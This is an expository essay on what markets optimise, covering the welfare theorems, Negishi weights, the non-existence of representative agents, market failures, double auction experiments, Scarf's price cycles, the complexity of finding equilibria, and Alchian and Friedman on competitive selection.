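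Even when all the assumptions hold, efficiency is a weak kind of optimality. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, imagines a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum needed to keep a group of slaves alive. This arrangement is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Starvation can also be efficient, if the starving cannot be fed without leaving some of the survivors worse off.

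Some supporters of free markets also dislike the word "optimal". Murphey (1999), in *Do Market Economies Allocate Resources Optimally?*, points out that an allocation can only be best in somebody's judgement. Consumers as a group have no mind to judge with, and an individual consumer would almost certainly prefer an allocation that gave them more. Murphey defends markets because people trade in them voluntarily, but entirely rejects the claim that markets allocate resources in the best possible way. This goes a little too far, since efficiency at least rules out waste.

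### The second theorem

The second welfare theorem is the converse of the first. Any Pareto efficient allocation will be a competitive equilibrium at some set of prices if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way.

The second theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first, most importantly convexity. For consumers, convexity means that someone who likes two baskets equally well likes any mixture of them at least as much. It fails for a person who would be equally happy with a flat in London or a flat in Edinburgh but has no use for half of each. For firms, it means that if two production plans are possible, so is any mixture of them, which rules out a factory that cannot run at half its normal scale. The first theorem does not need convexity because it starts from an existing equilibrium, whereas proving the second requires showing that suitable prices exist, and without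 convexity there may be none.

The redistribution is also hard to carry out because it must be lump-sum, meaning that people cannot change what they pay or receive by behaving differently. A government that wants to tax people with high earning power can see only what they earn, and they may respond to the tax by working less. Joseph Stiglitz's *The Revolution of Information Economics* says that the second theorem is in general false when information is imperfect. Hammond adds that even after the right redistribution, the economy may have several equilibria and could end up in a much less desirable one.

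The second theorem makes it hard to say what markets maximize. In an economy of two people, the efficient allocations usually form a curve, from nearly everything for one person to nearly everything for the other. With $n$ people, they typically form a surface with $n-1$ dimensions. A given distribution of wealth usually leads to one or a few points on that surface, and a different distribution leads to different points.

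### Negishi's weights

The Japanese economist Takashi Negishi worked out how to describe the point that the market reaches. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, subject to what the economy can produce. A utility function assigns higher numbers to baskets that a person likes more. The sum is

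$$W=\sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(x_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is person $i$'s marginal utility of income, the amount one more pound would add to their utility. Negishi assumes that there are no increasing returns to scale and that utility functions are concave, meaning that extra goods add less and less utility.

Negishi's weights are inverse to marginal utility because such weights make the existing distribution of wealth look ideal. Suppose an extra pound adds 1/108 to a rich person's utility and 1/36 to a poorer person's. A planner who gave both people equal weight could raise total utility by moving a pound from the rich person to the poor one. With weights of 108 and 36, a pound adds 1 to the weighted total whoever gets it, so the planner has no reason to move it.

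A small economy shows how much depends on these weights. It has two people, A and B, and 12 units each of two goods, $x$ and $y$. A prefers $x$ and B prefers $y$:

$$U_A=\tfrac23\ln x+\tfrac13\ln y,\qquad U_B=\tfrac13\ln x+\tfrac23\ln y$$

With these utility functions, A always spends two thirds of their wealth on $x$ and one third on $y$, and B does the reverse. An extra pound raises a person's utility by one divided by their wealth, so the Negishi weights are proportional to wealth.

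Suppose first that each person owns 6 units of each good. The situation is symmetrical, so both goods have the same price, say £1, and each person has £12 to spend. A buys 8 $x$ and 4 $y$, while B buys 4 $x$ and 8 $y$. The weights are 1:1.

Now suppose that A owns 9 units of each good and B owns 3. A has more to spend and likes $x$, so $x$ becomes more expensive. The market clears when $x$ costs £7 and $y$ costs £5. A's goods are then worth £108 and B's £36, so the weights are 3:1. A spends £72 on $x$ and £36 on $y$, which buys about 10.3 $x$ and 7.2 $y$. B gets the remaining 1.7 $x$ and 4.8 $y$.

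Each outcome can be scored with both sets of weights:

| Outcome | Score with weights 1:1 | Score with weights 3:1 |
|---|---|---|
| A owns half of everything | 3.70 | 7.39 |
| A owns three quarters of everything | 3.44 | 7.86 |

Each outcome maximizes the weighted sum under its own weights but not under the other's. People's tastes and the economy's goods are the same in both cases, and only ownership differs. The weighted sum therefore fails the stability test, as the claim about the duke's racehorses did.

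Unlike the function that gives the highest value to whatever happened, $W$ can be used to make predictions. An economist who knew the tastes, the goods and who owned them could work out the weights in advance and predict what A and B would consume. But the weights are a result of the calculation. In Negishi's method, one guesses the weights, finds the allocation that maximizes the weighted sum, and works out the shadow prices. In the unequal economy, weights of 1:1 give A 8 $x$ and 4 $y$, and the two prices are equal. At £1 each, that basket costs £12, but A owns goods worth £18. A's weight must rise until A's basket costs as much as A's goods are worth, which happens at 3:1. Negishi proved that some set of weights always balances everyone's budget, and used this to prove that an equilibrium exists.

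The weights also depend on the scale an economist chooses for each person's utility function, so they don't measure how much a market values each person. Doubling all the numbers in A's utility function would halve A's weight without changing what anyone buys.

Trade keeps changing who owns what, so the weights can shift. When a tin mine closes, for example, its owners become poorer and the owners of other tin mines become richer. Someone might compare ownership to the dial on a thermostat, which still has a target after the dial is turned, but a thermostat doesn't change its own setting. If a government moved 3 units of each good from A to B, the economy would go from the second outcome to the first, and nothing in the market would push it back.

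### Is there a utility function for the whole market?

A different function might work better, one that depends only on the economy's totals and not on who owns them. Economists often assume something like this when they model a whole country as a "representative agent", a single imaginary consumer whose choices match everyone's combined purchases.

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when total purchases depend only on prices and total income. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, summarize the conditions. Everyone must divide an extra pound among goods in the same way. In essence, this happens either when people have identical tastes and keep the same spending shares as they get richer, or when they spend all their extra income on the same single good. A and B don't meet these conditions, because moving £1 from B to A raises spending on $x$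 by 33p.

Gorman's second case describes some small markets fairly well. People who get richer, for example, buy hardly any more pencils. An economist can therefore add up what buyers are willing to pay for pencils, subtract the cost of making them, and say that a competitive pencil market maximizes the difference. Redistributing wealth would barely change the answer, so the pencil market roughly passes the stability test. The approximation fails for a whole economy because demand for goods such as housing and travel depends heavily on who has money.

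*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman 1992) mentions another special case, in which people have different tastes but each receives a fixed share of total income. A representative agent buys what the real consumers buy in total, but its preferences can still be a misleading guide to their welfare. Kirman describes an example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one of two situations and every person it represents prefers the other.

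In general, a group does not even have to buy consistently. No fixed tastes could explain the two baskets of fruit bought by the shopper in the earlier example, but two shoppers with stable tastes could buy the same baskets between them if one eats only apples and the other only pears. On Monday, when apples cost £2 and pears £1, the apple eater has £8 and the pear eater has £1, so they buy four apples and one pear. On Tuesday the prices swap and so do the budgets, so they buy one apple and four pears.

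Price changes can shift wealth by themselves, because a person who owns an orchard gets richer when fruit becomes dearer. In the 1970s three economists discovered how far this can go. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, took the first step, and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended it. Excess demand is the amount of each good that people want to buy, minus the amount they already have. As Kirman explains, the excess demand of a group of ordinary consumers inherits three properties from its members:

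- it changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change;
- its total value at current prices is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell;
- it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that these three properties are the only ones combined excess demand must have. For any function with these properties, there is a group of textbook consumers whose combined excess demand matches it at all prices above a minimum, which can be as small as one likes. The group may therefore choose one basket over another in one situation and reverse that choice in a different situation. It may also have several equilibria, generally with different Negishi weights. In that case, even a complete list of who owns what would not determine which weighted sum the market maximizes.

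The theorem relies on a minimum price, and *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) explains that the result does not extend in the obvious way to all positive prices. Kirman does not think this qualification affects the basic point. A more important limit is that Debreu was free to choose any tastes and possessions for the consumers, however strange. Kirman thinks real people may vary in ways that make their total demand better behaved, but that would be a fact about a particular population, which economists would have to establish with data.

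Groups can also be inconsistent over time. Jackson and Yariv mention their earlier proof that a group maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities will not, in general, stick to its plans if the members differ in patience. For example, suppose a couple share all their money and give each other's wishes equal weight. One values a pound next year at 90p today and the other at 50p, and each applies the same discount to every further year. On average they value next year's pound at 70p and a pound in two years at 53p. They would therefore take £100 now over £135 in a year, but they would choose £135 in two years over £100 in one. After the first year, they face the original choice again and take the £100.

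### Groups that cannot be exploited

Some AI safety researchers came to the same problem from the theory of agents. A common argument there is that any system without a utility function can be exploited. For instance, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until they ran out of money.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) offers markets as a counterexample. Nobody can run this trick on a market of sensible traders, because at some point in the circle a trader would have to accept a loss. Yet a market generally has no utility function over goods because, Wentworth argues, the distribution of wealth acts as a hidden variable. Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives an example similar to this one. Suppose an outsider offers A and B six grams of $y$ for five grams of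 $x$. If they own equal amounts, both goods have the same price and they accept. If A owns three quarters of the same total goods, the five grams of $x$ are worth more than the six grams of $y$, so they refuse.

Wentworth later decided the argument was wrong, and *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) explains why with an example of two friends sharing a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Offers of other pizzas arrive at random, and either friend can veto a swap. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They may therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

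They could do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John promises to allow trades of mushroom for anchovy, and David promises to allow trades of anchovy for pepperoni. A lottery decides whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni instead of mushroom some of the time, and both gain on average. If both promises take effect, the pair ranks all the pizzas in a single order, as one person would. Wentworth challenges economists with the economic version of this argument: if there is no representative agent, "why ain't you rich yet?" Anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge for the service.

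The challenge is a good one, and insurance companies already make money in roughly this way. But the contract works only if the friends sign it before they know what they will be offered, agree about the odds, and can enforce it. *Why Not Subagents?* itself lists different beliefs and new information as problems the argument does not yet handle. The contract also leaves out people who are not yet born, because they cannot sign it.

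Even a perfect set of contracts would not give the market an objective of its own, because each person's bargaining position when they signed would depend on what they owned. If A owned three quarters of everything, A and B would sign a different contract than if they owned equal shares, and their joint utility function would also be different.

### Where efficiency breaks down

So far the market has at least avoided waste, but that depends on the first theorem's assumptions.

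An externality is an effect on other people that does not pass through prices. In another example from *First Welfare Theorem*, A and B share two units each of two goods, say firewood and bread. B's score is B's firewood multiplied by B's bread. A's score is calculated the same way, minus one point for each unit of firewood B burns, because of the smoke. In equilibrium each has one unit of each good, so A scores 0 and B scores 1. If B instead had 3/4 of a unit of firewood and 4/3 of bread, B would still score 1, and A would have 5/4 of firewood and 2/3 of bread and score 1/12. The market does not reach this better allocation because A has no way to buy less smoke. A company that exposes strangers to a small risk of catastrophe creates the same kind of problem on a much larger scale.

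In principle, a market in smoke would solve this problem. Hammond describes a scheme in which each polluter pays a price equal to the total harm that a little more pollution does. But harm from pollution tends to violate convexity. Once a factory has killed all the fish in a river, further waste does the fishery no more harm. If fisheries could sell permission to pollute, then at any price above zero a fishery could close and offer to sell unlimited permission, so no positive price would balance supply and demand.

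Increasing returns cause a different failure. Suppose a program costs £1 million to write and nothing to copy. Of the people who want it, 100,000 would pay up to £20 and another 100,000 would pay up to £5. Since copies are free to make, denying one to anybody who wants it is wasteful. But at a price of zero, no company would recover the cost of writing the program. At any fixed price above zero, a company that could sell as many copies as it liked would want to sell an infinite number. So no competitive equilibrium exists in which anyone produces the program, and the first theorem does not apply. In practice, copyright lets one company choose the price. Its revenue would be £2 million at £20 and £1 million at £5, so it charges £20 and half the potential users go without. New drugs and trained AI models also cost much more to develop than to copy.

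Missing markets cause a subtler inefficiency. People cannot buy insurance against every misfortune, partly because insurers cannot observe everything that affects the risk. Comparing such an economy with one that has all the insurance would be unfair, so economists ask whether a planner who faced the same limits could make everyone better off. If not, they call the economy "constrained efficient." Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1986), in *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations*, showed that economies with missing financial markets are typically not constrained efficient. A planner could improve on the equilibrium just by changing how much people hold of the existing assets.

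The reason is that price changes move money between people. Suppose farmers who cannot insure against drought borrow to buy land, and must sell some of it when a drought comes. The more they have borrowed, the more land they sell and the lower its price falls. No farmer takes this into account, because one farmer's sales hardly affect the price. If all of them borrowed a little less, the price would fall less, and each farmer might receive an extra £1 in a drought at the expense of the people who buy the land. Say this £1 is worth £3 of today's money to a farmer, because he would be desperate by then, but only £1 to a buyer. The farmers could then pay the buyers £2 today for each extra £1, and both sides would gain. With drought insurance, farmers and buyers would already have traded until the £1 was worth the same to both, so no such deal could benefit both sides.

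Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, reached a similar conclusion for a wide range of economies, including those in which insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. They found that some tax or subsidy could almost always make people better off. Fire insurance is a simple case. Insured people are slightly careless, and everyone pays for the extra fires through higher premiums. A very small tax on candles, with the revenue returned to the public, barely reduces candle users' enjoyment but prevents some fires.

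These results mean that the first theorem cannot justify presuming that real markets are efficient, since all real economies lack some markets and some information. The results don't show that governments will find the right taxes or want to impose them.

### What should a firm maximize?

When markets are missing, the goal of maximizing profit may not determine what a firm should do. This is a problem for the common view that the market's objective is profit because that is what firms pursue.

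Suppose a company must choose between two plans for next year, when a dry summer and a wet one are equally likely. The Sun plan earns £100,000 if the summer is dry and nothing if it is wet, and the Rain plan does the opposite. People can buy and sell claims on the weather, and a promise of £1 in a dry summer costs 60p today, while a promise of £1 in a wet summer costs 40p. The Sun plan is then worth £60,000 and the Rain plan £40,000. Even a shareholder who owns a campsite and needs money most in wet summers should vote for the Sun plan, because selling its dry-summer income would pay for one and a half times as much wet-summer income as the Rain plan would provide. All the shareholders therefore agree, whatever their circumstances, and the manager can simply maximize the company's value.

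If nobody can trade claims on the weather, the shareholders no longer agree. The campsite owner wants the Rain plan, while a shareholder who owns an umbrella shop wants the Sun plan. Average profit is £50,000 under both plans, so it doesn't favor either. Even if the averages differed, a shareholder could sensibly prefer the plan with the lower average if it paid more when they needed the money. With three plans and three shareholders, each plan can lose a majority vote to one of the others.

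The manager could try to maximize the share price instead. To do that, the manager would have to guess how investors would value a pattern of income that nobody can currently buy, and a higher price does little for shareholders who don't plan to sell. Shareholders can also disagree when firms are large enough to influence prices. A pension fund that owns shares in every airline would prefer that the airlines not compete on fares, while someone who owns shares in only one might welcome a price war that their airline could win.

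This doesn't matter for many everyday decisions. If a factory can cut its heating bill without losing output, it makes more money in every kind of summer, so all its owners will approve. It does matter for large, risky investments whose returns people cannot trade separately. If the campsite owner held most of the company's shares and sold them to the owner of the umbrella shop, the company's best plan would change from Rain to Sun, even though its costs, its equipment and the weather forecast stayed the same.

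## Do real markets find the best allocation?

The first welfare theorem does not show that trading leads to equilibrium, but experiments can test whether it does in small markets. The experimenter tells each trader how much a good is worth to them, so the experimenter can work out the best possible result in advance and compare it with what the traders achieve.

### Gains from trade

Suppose four people each have a ticket to the same concert, and four others want to go. The sellers will accept no less than £30, £50, £70 and £90. The buyers will pay no more than £100, £80, £60 and £40. If the £100 buyer gets the £30 seller's ticket for £45, the buyer is £55 better off and the seller £15, so together they gain £70. A different price would divide the £70 differently without changing the total. Economists call the total gain from all trades the surplus. Allocative efficiency is the surplus that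 traders achieve as a percentage of the largest surplus possible.

The largest surplus here is £100, and a single price of £65 would produce it. At that price only the £100 and £80 buyers want to buy, and only the £30 and £50 sellers want to sell. But traders who bargain separately can do worse, even if nobody ever makes a loss:

| Who trades (buyer's limit with seller's limit) | Surplus | Efficiency |
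|---|---|---|
| £100 with £30, £80 with £50 | £100 | 100% |
| £100 with £30, £80 with £70, £60 with £50 | £90 | 90% |
| £100 with £90, £80 with £70, £60 with £50, £40 with £30 | £40 | 40% |

### Smith's classroom markets

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported ten markets of this kind, most of them made up of students. Each buyer got a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller got a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, anyone could call out an offer and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction because both buyers and sellers name prices. When the time was up, Smith reopened the market with the same cards.

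In the first test, the cards implied an equilibrium price of $2.00 and six sales. The average price rose from $1.80 in the first period to $2.03 in the fifth, when the traders made six sales. Prices moved strongly towards equilibrium in eight of the ten tests, although the traders knew only their own cards and the offers they heard.

In another test, Smith gave buyers new cards that raised the equilibrium price from about $3.13 to $3.45. Prices overshot to an average of $3.68, then fell to $3.52 in the next period. They did not return to the old level, so the market was not tending toward one fixed price.

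The trading rules also mattered. When only sellers could call out prices, the average price fell below equilibrium after the first period and stayed there until Smith let buyers call out prices too. In another market, every seller had the same minimum price of $3.10, and prices stayed about 20 cents above it. Smith repeated that design with real money, including 5 cents just for completing a trade, and by the third period every sale was at $3.10.

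### Traders who bid at random

Smith's students were trying to make a profit, but Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced people with six buyer programs and six seller programs that made random offers. Each seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random amount between zero and the good's value to it. The programs had no memory and did not learn, yet they achieved about 99% of the possible surplus, almost exactly what business students achieved with the same costs and values. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the two researchers spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

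The ticket market helps show why this works. If buyers bid at random up to their limits, the £100 buyer bids above £50 half the time, the £60 buyer one time in six, and the £40 buyer never. Only the highest bid stands, so the people who value tickets most tend to get them first. When the wrong person trades, that person is usually close to the margin, like the £60 buyer in the table's second row, and the loss is small. Sunder used a simple mathematical model with one buyer and one seller who ought to trade and an unlimited number of others who might displace them, and found that expected efficiency never fell below about 80%.

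Gode and Sunder also tried programs that ignored their own costs and values and named any price from $1 to $200. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that these programs' prices did not settle and that their efficiency was no more than about 90%. Efficiency depends heavily on the costs and values, so 90% is not necessarily a good result. In the ticket market, selling all four tickets would give an efficiency of 40%, no matter who bought from whom.

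The result for prices has not held up as well. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not roughly mirror images. For instance, if plenty of sellers have the same cost, the equilibrium price equals that cost, but sellers who choose at random nearly always ask for more. Cliff and Bruten gave the programs a simple learning rule, which brought their prices much closer to those of human traders. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (Gjerstad and Shachat) found that prices within a trading period had a typical standard deviation of 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people.

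The allocation can be efficient even when prices are this erratic. If the £100 buyer paid £95 for a ticket and the £80 buyer paid £50, the surplus would still be £100, as long as they bought from the £30 and £50 sellers.

A second objection is that the efficiency comes partly from the traders' own rationality. Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. But a buyer who values a ticket at £60 may have £500 in the bank, so his budget wouldn't stop him from paying more than £60. The auctioneer doesn't know what the ticket is worth to him and has no reason to stop him either. Gjerstad and Shachat rightly conclude that the ban describes the traders' own rationality, and Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, largely agrees. The auction's rules can make up for a lot of poor bidding, but only if the traders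 can recognize a bad deal.

### Outside the laboratory

In real markets, nobody assigns traders their values and costs, so nobody can calculate efficiency directly. *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) tested a model of random orders against data from the London Stock Exchange. Ladley reports that the model explained 96% of the variance in the gap between the best buying and selling prices. This is good evidence that trading rules shape prices, but it does not show that the shares went to the traders who valued them most.

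Smith's buyers also could not resell what they bought. In other experiments Ladley describes, traders could resell an asset that paid dividends, and its price often rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that market power also consistently moved prices away from equilibrium.

Even a perfectly efficient market measures how much people want something by what they will pay for it. If the £40 buyer inherited a fortune and would then pay £200, the efficient allocation would give them a ticket.

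### Prices that go in circles

In a whole economy, the price of one good affects the demand for others and the income of everyone who sells it. The French economist Léon Walras imagined that an auctioneer could find all the prices by *tâtonnement*, or "groping", much as Lange's planning board would. The auctioneer changes each price in proportion to the gap between demand and supply, and nobody trades until demand equals supply for every good.

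If $z_j(p)$ is the excess demand for good $j$ at prices $p$, the rule in continuous time is

$$\frac{dp_j}{dt}=z_j(p)$$

Lange had assumed that such prices would settle. Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) showed that they need not, even when every consumer behaves sensibly.

One of Scarf's examples has three people and three goods, which we can call bread, cheese and wine. Ana owns one unit of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. Ben owns one unit of cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine. Cal owns one unit of wine and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. In equilibrium, all three prices are equal, and each person has half a unit of each of the two goods they want.

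Now suppose that bread starts at £2 and the others at £1. Ana sells some bread and can afford 2/3 of a unit each of bread and cheese. Ben can afford 1/2 each of cheese and wine, and Cal 1/3 each of wine and bread. Total demand is 1 unit of bread, 7/6 of cheese and 5/6 of wine. The auctioneer therefore leaves the price of bread unchanged at first, although that is the price out of line, and raises the price of cheese. Once cheese is more expensive than wine, bread is in surplus and its price falls. But Ben is now richer and wants more wine, so wine replaces cheese as the most expensive good, and later bread replaces wine.

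A short proof shows that this never ends. Under the auctioneer's rule, two quantities stay constant:

$$p_b^2+p_c^2+p_w^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_b\,p_c\,p_w$$

At the starting prices, the squares sum to 6 and the product is 2. Three equal prices with squares that also sum to 6 would each be about £1.41, and their product would be about 2.83. Since the product stays at 2, the prices can never become equal.

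Prices behave similarly when people trade without an auctioneer. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports double auctions with human traders in economies based on Scarf's. Average prices circled or converged as the theory predicted, and when they circled, they moved in the predicted direction. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, also found that the same equilibrium can be stable under one adjustment rule and unstable under another.

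### When price adjustment minimizes a function

The auctioneer's rule does work in some economies. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow, H. D. Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved that prices converge if raising the price of any good always increases demand for all the others. Scarf's example doesn't meet this condition, because Ana buys less bread when cheese gets more expensive.

A Fisher market, after the American economist Irving Fisher, is another such case. In this market, buyers bring fixed sums of money to spend on a fixed stock of goods. If doubling a person's basket also doubles their utility, the equilibrium solves a problem that Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale first studied in 1959:

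$$\max_x \sum_i B_i\ln u_i(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i x_{ij}\le s_j$$

Here $B_i$ is buyer $i$'s budget, $u_i$ is their utility, $x_{ij}$ is how much of good $j$ they receive, and $s_j$ is the supply of that good. The equilibrium prices are the shadow prices of this problem, and they minimize a second function:

$$\Phi(p)=\sum_j s_j\,p_j-\sum_i B_i\ln e_i(p)$$

where $e_i(p)$ is the least that buyer $i$ must spend to get one unit of utility. If the price of good $j$ rises slightly, $\Phi$ changes at a rate equal to the supply of that good minus the demand for it. Raising prices when demand exceeds supply therefore means moving downhill on $\Phi$. Computer scientists call this gradient descent, and they train neural networks in a similar way. The function $\Phi$ is shaped like a bowl, with no false bottoms, so small enough steps lead to the equilibrium. Yun Kuen Cheung, Richard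 Cole and Nikhil Devanur developed this connection in 2013.

Consider A and B from the two-person economy with 12 units each of $x$ and $y$, and give each of them a fixed £12. Apart from a constant,

$$\Phi=12p_x+12p_y-12\ln p_x-12\ln p_y$$

If $x$ costs £2 and $y$ costs £1, A and B together want only 6 of the 12 units of $x$, so its price falls. As it falls to £1, $\Phi$ drops from 27.7 to its minimum of 24. But $\Phi$ depends on the budgets. If A has £18 and B has £6, the minimum moves to about £1.17 for $x$ and 83p for $y$. The budgets act as the Negishi weights here, so this objective also fails the stability test.

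With fixed budgets, prices would settle even in Scarf's economy. If Ana, Ben and Cal each had £1 to spend, whatever their goods sold for, the same tastes and supplies would give a bowl-shaped function of prices with its lowest point at £1 for each good. In the original example, each price change also changes people's incomes, which keeps the prices circling.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

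A cleverer method than *tâtonnement* might find equilibrium prices in every economy, but research on a class of problems called PPAD provides strong evidence that no method can always do so quickly.

Imagine a huge building whose rooms are joined by one-way corridors. No room has more than one way in or more than one way out, and you start in a room with a way out but no way in. You can never return to a room you have visited, because it would need another entrance, so your path must end somewhere. But if there are $2^{100}$ rooms and you can see only the next one, reaching the end could take 40 trillion years, even at a billion rooms a second. PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into a search like this, where a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find.

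In 2009 Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD. This is true even when each person's utility is just the sum of what they get from each good, with diminishing returns. If someone fixed the Negishi weights, finding the best allocation would be much easier, more like Shalizi's planning problem, because the hard part is finding weights that balance everyone's budget.

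This applies to markets as well as planners, because a computer could simulate a market's trades one by one. If a market always reached equilibrium quickly, simulating it would be a fast way to compute the equilibrium. The proof does not rule out a fast method, though most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It also concerns only the worst cases, so actual economies may be easier.

### Trading without common prices

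The economist Robert Axtell suggests that real markets avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on finding a single set of prices. In the model in Axtell (1999), *The Complexity of Exchange*, people meet in pairs and swap goods whenever both gain. With $A$ people and $N$ goods, the number of meetings they need to reach a Pareto efficient allocation is proportional to $AN^2$. The number of meetings per person therefore stays the same as the population grows. It quadruples when the number of goods doubles, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

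However, the allocation they reach depends on the terms and order of their trades. Suppose that A and B each start with 6 units of $x$ and 6 of $y$. A may give up 1.7 $y$ for 2.3 $x$ if A bargains well, or 2.3 $y$ for 1.7 $x$ if B does. Either deal leaves both people better off, with essentially nothing left to gain from further trade. In a large population, the order in which people meet has similar effects. Axtell (2005) notes that different people pay different prices and that trading itself changes the distribution of wealth.

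Pairs also cannot make every useful trade. In Scarf's economy, Ana wants Ben's cheese but has only bread, which Ben does not want. Every other pair has the same problem, so nobody trades unless all three trade together or someone accepts a good in order to pass it on. Axtell's later model allows larger groups, but Ghosal and Porter object that it assumes these groups have a great deal of information about their members. But in the cases simulated in *Stable processes of exchange* (Maroulis and Reiter, 2008), trading led to Pareto efficient outcomes with high probability.

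### What does trading increase?

A swap that benefits both people and affects nobody else raises every weighted sum of utilities with positive weights. Voluntary trade therefore has a direction, but it does not favour any one of those sums over the others. It stops when no one can find another mutually beneficial deal, and the final allocation depends on what people owned at the start and whom they met.

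In a single market, a double auction, where both buyers and sellers can name prices, usually comes close to the largest possible surplus in money, provided that people buy the good to use it and traders refuse to make losses. This claim passes the naming test because the experimenter specifies the surplus before trading begins. It also roughly passes the stability test for cheap goods such as pencils. In a whole economy, prices minimize a known function only in special cases such as Fisher markets, and even there the function changes with the distribution of money.

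## What does competition between firms select for?

Real firms can go bankrupt, unlike the students in Smith's classroom markets. Profitable firms can expand, while firms that keep losing money eventually close. Market selection is the growth of some firms or investors relative to others through profit, loss, reinvestment and exit. Some economists have argued that it makes an economy behave as if every firm maximized profit, even if no manager knows how to.

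### Alchian's travellers

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian doubts that "maximize profit" is usable advice, because managers who cannot foresee the future have to choose between ranges of possible results. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has less risk of a large loss, neither is the "maximum". Afterwards, though, each firm has either made a profit or not, and Alchian argues that this alone decides which firms survive.

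To show how much an economist can predict without assuming foresight, Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving the next day, although none of them planned it. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will soon be there instead, even though no driver has changed course.

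Alchian applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that it has not changed the size of its workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average number of workers per machine falls, as textbook theory predicts, without any firm changing its methods.

Survival is weak evidence of skill. In an example that Alchian takes from the French mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. So a company's survival for a hundred years does not prove that it was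 well run, unless we also know how many companies started out and what risks they took.

Alchian claimed only that surviving firms were better than their actual rivals, not that they were the best possible firms, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Managers can improve by trial and error but may still miss the best option. Alchian compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but might have to climb down again to reach the top of the mound.

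### Friedman's stronger claim

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that he solves equations before each one, even though he doesn't, because a player who could not get much the same results would not be an expert. Similarly, Friedman argued, a firm may set its prices by habit or even by chance. If it happens to do what a profit maximizer would do, it prospers and can expand; otherwise it loses money and can survive only with outside resources. Selection is therefore supposed to push firms toward behaving as if they maximized profit, however they actually make decisions.

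Competition can select only among firms that exist. If no bakery has thought of slicing its bread, competition cannot favour bakeries that slice it. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) notes that Alchian was well aware of this limit.

Selection can spread a practice only if firms keep to it as they grow, so Friedman's mention of chance creates another difficulty. A shop that sets its prices by rolling dice may hit on the best price in January and grow. In February it rolls again, so its growth has not made good pricing any more common.

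The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in detail. *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson, 1994) describes Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) as an attempt to find when selection would favour maximizers. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter recalled that the answer depended on several issues Friedman never mentioned. The evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that their colleagues too readily assumed that every animal trait was the best solution to some problem, and *A Tale of Two Classics* argues that their complaint also applies to Friedman's essay.

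The economist Edith Penrose objected to comparing firms with organisms. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she argued in 1952 that an analogy explains something only if the two cases have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because people run them for a purpose, usually to make money. This does little to weaken Alchian's argument, which allows for purposeful behavior and requires only that some firms do better than others.

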